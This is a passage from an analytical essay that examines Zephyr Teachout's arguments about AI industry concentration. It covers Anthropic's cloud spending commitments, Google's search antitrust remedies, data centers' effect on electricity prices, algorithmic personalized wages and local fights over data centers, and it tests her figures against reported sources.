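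The prospectus also suggests that the investors have limited control over how Anthropic is run. Its founders can largely direct the company through a special class of shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts the ceiling on Amazon's stake at 12 percent, below the mid-to-high teens that Fortune (2026) had estimated in June. Fortune put Google's stake at roughly 14 percent, with a limit set by contract. But Google has some leverage, because it can tie its later $30 billion to revenue targets.

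Anthropic's spending commitments bind it more tightly. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion. The table compares the latest figures with those in the FTC's report. The $250 billion is the additional purchase that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025.

| Investor and lab | Investment by January 2025 | Lab's cloud commitment then | Latest figure |
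|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | $250 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | At least $110.0 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | None | None | At least $44.9 billion |

The new spending commitments are far larger than the investments. Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by late 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and Anthropic must spend about six times that on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Most of that money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors, so "circular spending" describes the early deals better than the current ones.

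Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, which makes it costly to switch. If it had promised to pay $10 for some computing and a rival cloud offered the same computing for $8, switching would bring its total spending to $18, so the rival couldn't win the business even with a lower price. A new cloud company thus has trouble competing for one of the industry's largest customers until the contracts run out.

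The contracts also protect Anthropic. It pays only as the cloud companies deliver capacity, and a long agreement reserves machines they might otherwise rent to someone else. By Mowshowitz's count, the three cloud companies account for only about a third of the roughly $800 billion Anthropic has committed to compute. A start-up that can't promise billions doesn't get the reserved machines or the bargaining power.

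Anthropic also sells its models through the cloud companies. Their marketplaces, where business customers choose among AI models, accounted for 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, up from 11 percent in 2023. Marketplace customers already have an account with the cloud company, which could steer them toward its own model. Anthropic could therefore lose those sales even if it had all the compute it wanted.

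### Google's search case and the market for AI assistants

Most people find an AI assistant through a phone, a browser or a search engine, and Google has a strong position in all three. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through contracts that paid Apple and others to make Google the default. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. It also wanted to bar Google from investing in "query-based AI product" companies, which could have affected Google's stake in Anthropic (Reason, 2025). The department dropped that request in March 2025, so Mehta did not have to decide whether Google could own part of an AI lab.

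In September 2025, Judge Mehta declined to order the sale of Chrome and let Google keep paying for placement. But he prohibited exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and its AI assistant, Gemini (Above the Law, *Judge Mehta's Google Antitrust Remedies*). According to Sharma's *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (2026), the final judgment in December limited default contracts to one year and stopped Google from tying its services together. Google must also share its search index and some user data with qualified competitors.

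Under these terms, a phone maker that takes Google's money can install a rival assistant next to Gemini, but it will probably still give the best position to the highest bidder. If Google offers $10 a phone and a lab can afford only $4, Gemini gets that position, though the lab can bid again a year later. The remedy mainly helps labs that have money or a product that phone makers really want.

Teachout does not appear to have commented on the ruling, but Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that the remedies did not match the severity of the offenses. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to break up Google, in a separate case about online advertising. The institute has asked an appeals court to order stronger remedies in the search case.

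Mehta gave the rapid progress of AI as one reason for restraint. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, he thought a sweeping remedy such as a breakup was hard to justify in a changing market. Teachout has the opposite concern, that Google's infrastructure gives it power over the companies that might challenge it. The labs' recent success supports Mehta, since their products can draw users away from search. But his reasoning is most persuasive if the challengers are independent of Google. Anthropic, one of the strongest, has Google as a major shareholder and owes it at least $121.3 billion for computing.

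## Electricity bills, wages set from personal data, and local fights over data centers

Teachout has written that AI and concentrated corporate power also affect people's utility bills, their wages and the land near their homes. Far more people pay for electricity than rent computing power or own part of an AI lab.

### The "AI tax" on electricity

In *Americans Are Being Bled Dry by Hidden Taxes*, her column of 9 April 2026, Teachout blames high electricity bills on three "private taxes". The "AI tax" is the rising cost of a grid that has to support AI. The "utility tax" is what investor-owned utilities, which hold regional monopolies, charge beyond a fair price. She estimates this overcharge at $5 billion a year over the past 30 years. The "war tax" comes from Donald Trump's attack on Iran, which led to the closing of the Strait of Hormuz. Foreign buyers who lost their gas supply from Qatar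 now bid for American gas, which doesn't pass through the strait, so American power plants pay more too.

Teachout's first figure for the AI tax is a rise in wholesale electricity prices of "well over 250 percent" in high-demand areas such as the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. It seems to come from a Bloomberg analysis of tens of thousands of locations. According to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025), the analysis found that power cost as much as 267 percent more than five years earlier at some places near data centers. But this was the most extreme result, and the comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand for power. The figure also covers only wholesale prices, while household bills include wires, maintenance and the utility's profit.

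Teachout misstates the second figure. She writes that Goldman Sachs expects 40 percent of future electricity costs to come from data centers' demand. SupplyChainBrain's *Data Centers Fuel Surge in U.S. Electricity Prices* reports that the bank expects data centers to account for 40 percent of the growth in demand over the next decade, not 40 percent of costs. If demand grew from 100 units to 120, data centers would add 8 of the 20 new units, which is less than 7 percent of the total. Their share of costs could be larger than that, because extra demand can raise the price everyone pays.

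Goldman's price forecast is milder than Teachout's language. Rogelberg (2026), in *Middle-class Americans are paying for the data center and AI boom*, reports that Goldman's analysts expected consumer electricity prices to rise 6 percent from 2026 to 2027 and 3 percent the year after. The analysts agree with Teachout that the people who suffer most are poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income on electricity, and households in regions with many data centers, where prices rise more.

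The best evidence for an AI tax comes from PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. Its independent monitor found that data centers accounted for $7.3 billion, or 45 percent, of the cost of the 2025 auction, according to Bloomberg's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025). Data centers added $16.1 billion across that auction and the previous one. That is about $240 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

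A month after Teachout's column, the monitor published figures that further supported her case. E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) reports that wholesale power in the region cost $136.53 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2026, up from $77.78 a year earlier. If wholesale power made up $40 of a hypothetical $100 household bill, the increase would add about $30 once the utility passed it on. The monitor blamed the actual and expected growth of large data centers. The war can explain little of the rise, because it began on 28 February and affected only the last month of the quarter.

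The rest of the country looks different. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that retail electricity prices rose 2.5 percent more than inflation in 2025, after years of roughly keeping pace with it (E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*). The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* attributes the increases to demand and to several regional costs, including storm recovery, stronger grids and volatile fuel prices. New demand can also make power cheaper. If ten equal customers share $100 of fixed grid costs, each pays $10, and an eleventh lowers that to about $9, as long as serving the new customer requires no new construction. Energy Secretary Chris Wright makes this argument in the Washington Examiner's *Price shock*, where he calls demand growth "your friend". The argument fails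 in a region like PJM, where supply is already short.

Only part of the AI tax is related to monopoly. A hundred small companies building the same data centers would push up the price of power just as much as a few giants. Monopoly matters more for who pays. A utility whose customers can't leave can build a line for one data center and spread the cost over every household it serves. Sadasivam reports in *Data centers are straining the grid* that more than 30 states have proposed or adopted special rates to prevent this. These rates make very large users pay for the equipment they need and for the risk that they abandon a project and leave other customers with the bill. In March 2026 Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and others signed a White House pledge to cover such costs themselves, but the pledge is voluntary and the White House set up no way to check compliance.

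Teachout's main remedy is for states and local governments to build their own solar, wind and water power, with batteries to store it. She also wants more competition in natural gas and an end to mergers between utilities. Local renewables are a good answer to the war tax, because they use no fuel whose price a war could raise, and a town that owns its solar panels pays no return to a utility's shareholders. They do less about the AI tax, because a town on PJM's grid would still pay PJM's prices whenever its own panels and batteries fell short. Special rates for large users address the AI tax more directly by charging the data centers themselves, but Teachout's column doesn't mention such rates.

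### Pay set for one worker at a time

Teachout introduced the term "surveillance wages" in *When Big Brother Is Your Boss*, published in The Nation on 5 January 2022. She predicted that within ten years Americans would come to accept wages that change constantly and differ between coworkers, unless the law prevented it. Her early example was the meat company Tyson, which pays chicken farmers different rates for the same work and forbids them to compare rates. She expected the practice to spread because a few employers dominate many labor markets, unions have declined, and software for tracking workers has become cheap and common.

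Her article *Algorithmic Personalized Wages* (2023) sorts individualized pay into five types. The examples below come from *Surveillance Wages*, her shorter version for a law and political economy blog.

| Type of pay | How the employer sets it | Teachout's example |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity-based | Measures output and time in fine detail | Amazon can dock pay for a long break as it happens |
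| Bonuses and demerits | Offers rewards and penalties, often as a game | Warehouse games that earned workers "Swag Bucks" |
| Behavioral | Predicts from personal data how a worker will respond | A lower wage for someone in debt |
| Dynamic | Follows supply and demand from hour to hour | Caregivers' pay that depends on the time of day |
| Experimental | Varies pay to test how workers react | Instacart's repeated changes to delivery pay |

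Several of these types of pay are older than computers. Factories paid by the piece a century ago, and night shifts have long paid more than day shifts. Behavioral pay is the newest and most disturbing type, and Teachout admits it has the fewest examples. Her worker in debt is a hypothetical example of what an employer could do.

In a hypothetical example, one worker would accept $14 an hour and another wouldn't work for less than $19. An employer that needs both and pays a single wage has to offer $19, so an hour from each costs $38. If it knows what each would accept and can pay them differently, it pays $14 and $19, or $33 in total. The whole $5 saving comes out of the first worker's pay. If a rival employer then offers the first worker $18, the original employer has to match the offer. Its total rises to $37, and it saves only $1 by knowing what each worker would accept.

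Personal data is therefore most valuable to an employer whose workers have few other job options. Hepner (2026), a lawyer at the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, applies the same reasoning to consumer prices in *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner*. Hepner told a Senate subcommittee that a company can charge people different prices only if it has some market power.

Personal wages can also create a job. At a single wage of $14, the employer in the example could hire only the first worker. To hire the second, it would have to pay both workers $19, which would add $24 an hour to its costs ($19 for the second worker and a $5 raise for the first). If the second worker produced $21 an hour, the employer would leave the position empty. With personal wages, hiring the second worker would add only $19 an hour, so the employer would fill the position, though at the lowest pay that person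 would take.

Teachout's main objection concerns power, so this gain wouldn't persuade her. She describes workers in a state of "rational paranoia", who can't tell whether their pay fell because of a mistake, an experiment or something they said. She fears such workers might avoid talking about a union or politics, and cites a survey in which 16 percent of workers said they had experienced or seen political retaliation on the job. The survey makes her fear plausible, but it wasn't about pay set by algorithm.

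### How far individual pay has spread

The evidence is best for app-based work. Ride-hail drivers in California found in an experiment that Uber and Lyft offered them different pay for the same trips. For ordinary employment, Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón audited 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers. In *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, they judged 20 of the companies highly likely to enable surveillance pay. Five of those sell to customer-service employers, four sell to health care, and nine sell across many industries. Sixteen of the 20 connect their products directly to payroll or personnel systems.

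Dubal and Negrón conclude that the practice is spreading rapidly, but their audit can't establish that because it examined products, not payslips. They name Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive among the companies using such tools, without showing that any of them pays two people differently for the same job. Much of their wording is tentative ("very likely", "we suspect"). Also, 4 percent of vendors could serve far more or far less than 4 percent of workers. The audit does show that an employer can already buy most of what it would need to set pay this way. This fits Teachout's blog summary, where she wrote that she assumed these techniques were "not yet the norm" but that companies were putting the infrastructure in place.

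American minimum-wage law sets a floor, and civil-rights law forbids paying someone less because of race or sex, but Teachout notes that outside state law nothing stops an employer from using a worker's debts to set a lower wage. She wants large employers to set pay by job, on a fixed scale, and also proposes limits on data collection and stronger antitrust enforcement. Dubal wants an outright ban on setting wages from personal data. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions*, she asks whether a ban should cover only companies with a controlling market share, a limit she credits to Teachout. That limit suits the two-worker example, where a rival employer's bid removes most of the harm, but it wouldn't help someone at a small company whose pay changes unpredictably every week.

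As of 4 August 2026, when Hepner testified, no outright ban on pricing from personal data had become law anywhere in the country. Colorado's legislature passed a bill against using personal data to set prices or wages, but the governor vetoed it. A bill in Congress, H.R. 4640, also covers both. Maryland has a new law on prices, but Hepner thinks it has so many exceptions that it weakens older consumer protections.

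Surveillance wages are only loosely connected to the cloud. Amazon appears in both arguments, but in this one as an employer. Most of the vendors in the audit are specialist software companies, and a hospital chain that dominates its town could use their products to hold down nurses' pay even if the AI industry had hundreds of competitors. Separating the cloud from the businesses that run on it would not change that hospital chain's power over its nurses.

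### Towns against data centers

Teachout is most hopeful about local politics. In her column *The Midterms Are Over, and We Won* (5 November 2026), she urges readers to spend less time on Trump's poll numbers and more on their towns, where she thinks people learn to act together despite their differences. Her main example is the campaign against data centers, which she had earlier compared to the Boston Tea Party. She reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, and that the number of opposition groups grew from under 150 in spring 2025 to over 800 by the time she wrote.

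Both counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of the consulting firm 10a Labs, which helps clients judge the political risks to large data centers and so has some interest in finding a lot of opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) values the 75 projects at about $130 billion and counts 833 groups in 49 states at the end of March, so the number Teachout presented as current was seven months old. The starting figure of 142 groups comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which examined only 28 states. Some of the apparent growth must come from searching more states, but not all of it, because the count also more than doubled from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

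"Blocked or delayed" also covers different outcomes. Data Center Watch counts a project as delayed if opposition disrupts its timetable while the developer keeps seeking permits, and as blocked if the developer withdraws it under local pressure, even if a similar one appears nearby. The first report listed $18 billion of blocked projects, including a single $14 billion development in Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew that project in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area three months later.

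Teachout also chose figures from the record quarter, although second-quarter figures were available well before her column. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported in September that opponents had blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. The drop from the record doesn't mean the movement is fading. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion, though cancellations are a narrower measure than delays. Governments have also begun to act before developers propose projects. New York has imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026).

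She is right that the opposition crosses party lines. In the first Data Center Watch report, 55 percent of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats. Warrenton, Virginia, fits her picture of self-government particularly well. In November 2024, its voters removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data center. But only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to a survey Fortune (2026) covered. Most opponents are therefore expressing an opinion about AI or the companies behind it rather than drawing on experience of local politics.

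In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders share Teachout's fear of concentrated power but doubt that local fights over data centers reduce it. They argue that AI companies can withstand losing many sites, and that arguments over land distract people from the companies' plans to capture the value of whole industries. They find that opponents do best against speculative, early-stage proposals. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 residents, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the township settled, and construction is going ahead. Schneier and Sanders would rather have states regulate AI and tax AI computing, and have governments develop AI under public control.

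Teachout could answer that people who have never won a zoning fight are unlikely to win a national one. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) gives her some support. It treats the land disputes as a stand-in for the question of who controls AI, a question that candidates of both parties then took up. Teachout doesn't present local action as a substitute for antitrust law, and in the same column she also calls for a national anti-corruption movement.

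A bigger problem for Teachout is that successful opposition could help the companies she wants to restrain. If rich developers can outlast lawsuits that stop speculative ones, local resistance will mostly remove smaller competitors. A long moratorium would also make computing power scarcer, which would strengthen the owners of existing data centers against the labs that rent from them. Towns and states could avoid some of this by using their power to refuse as leverage, for example approving a data center only if its owner pays for the new power lines.
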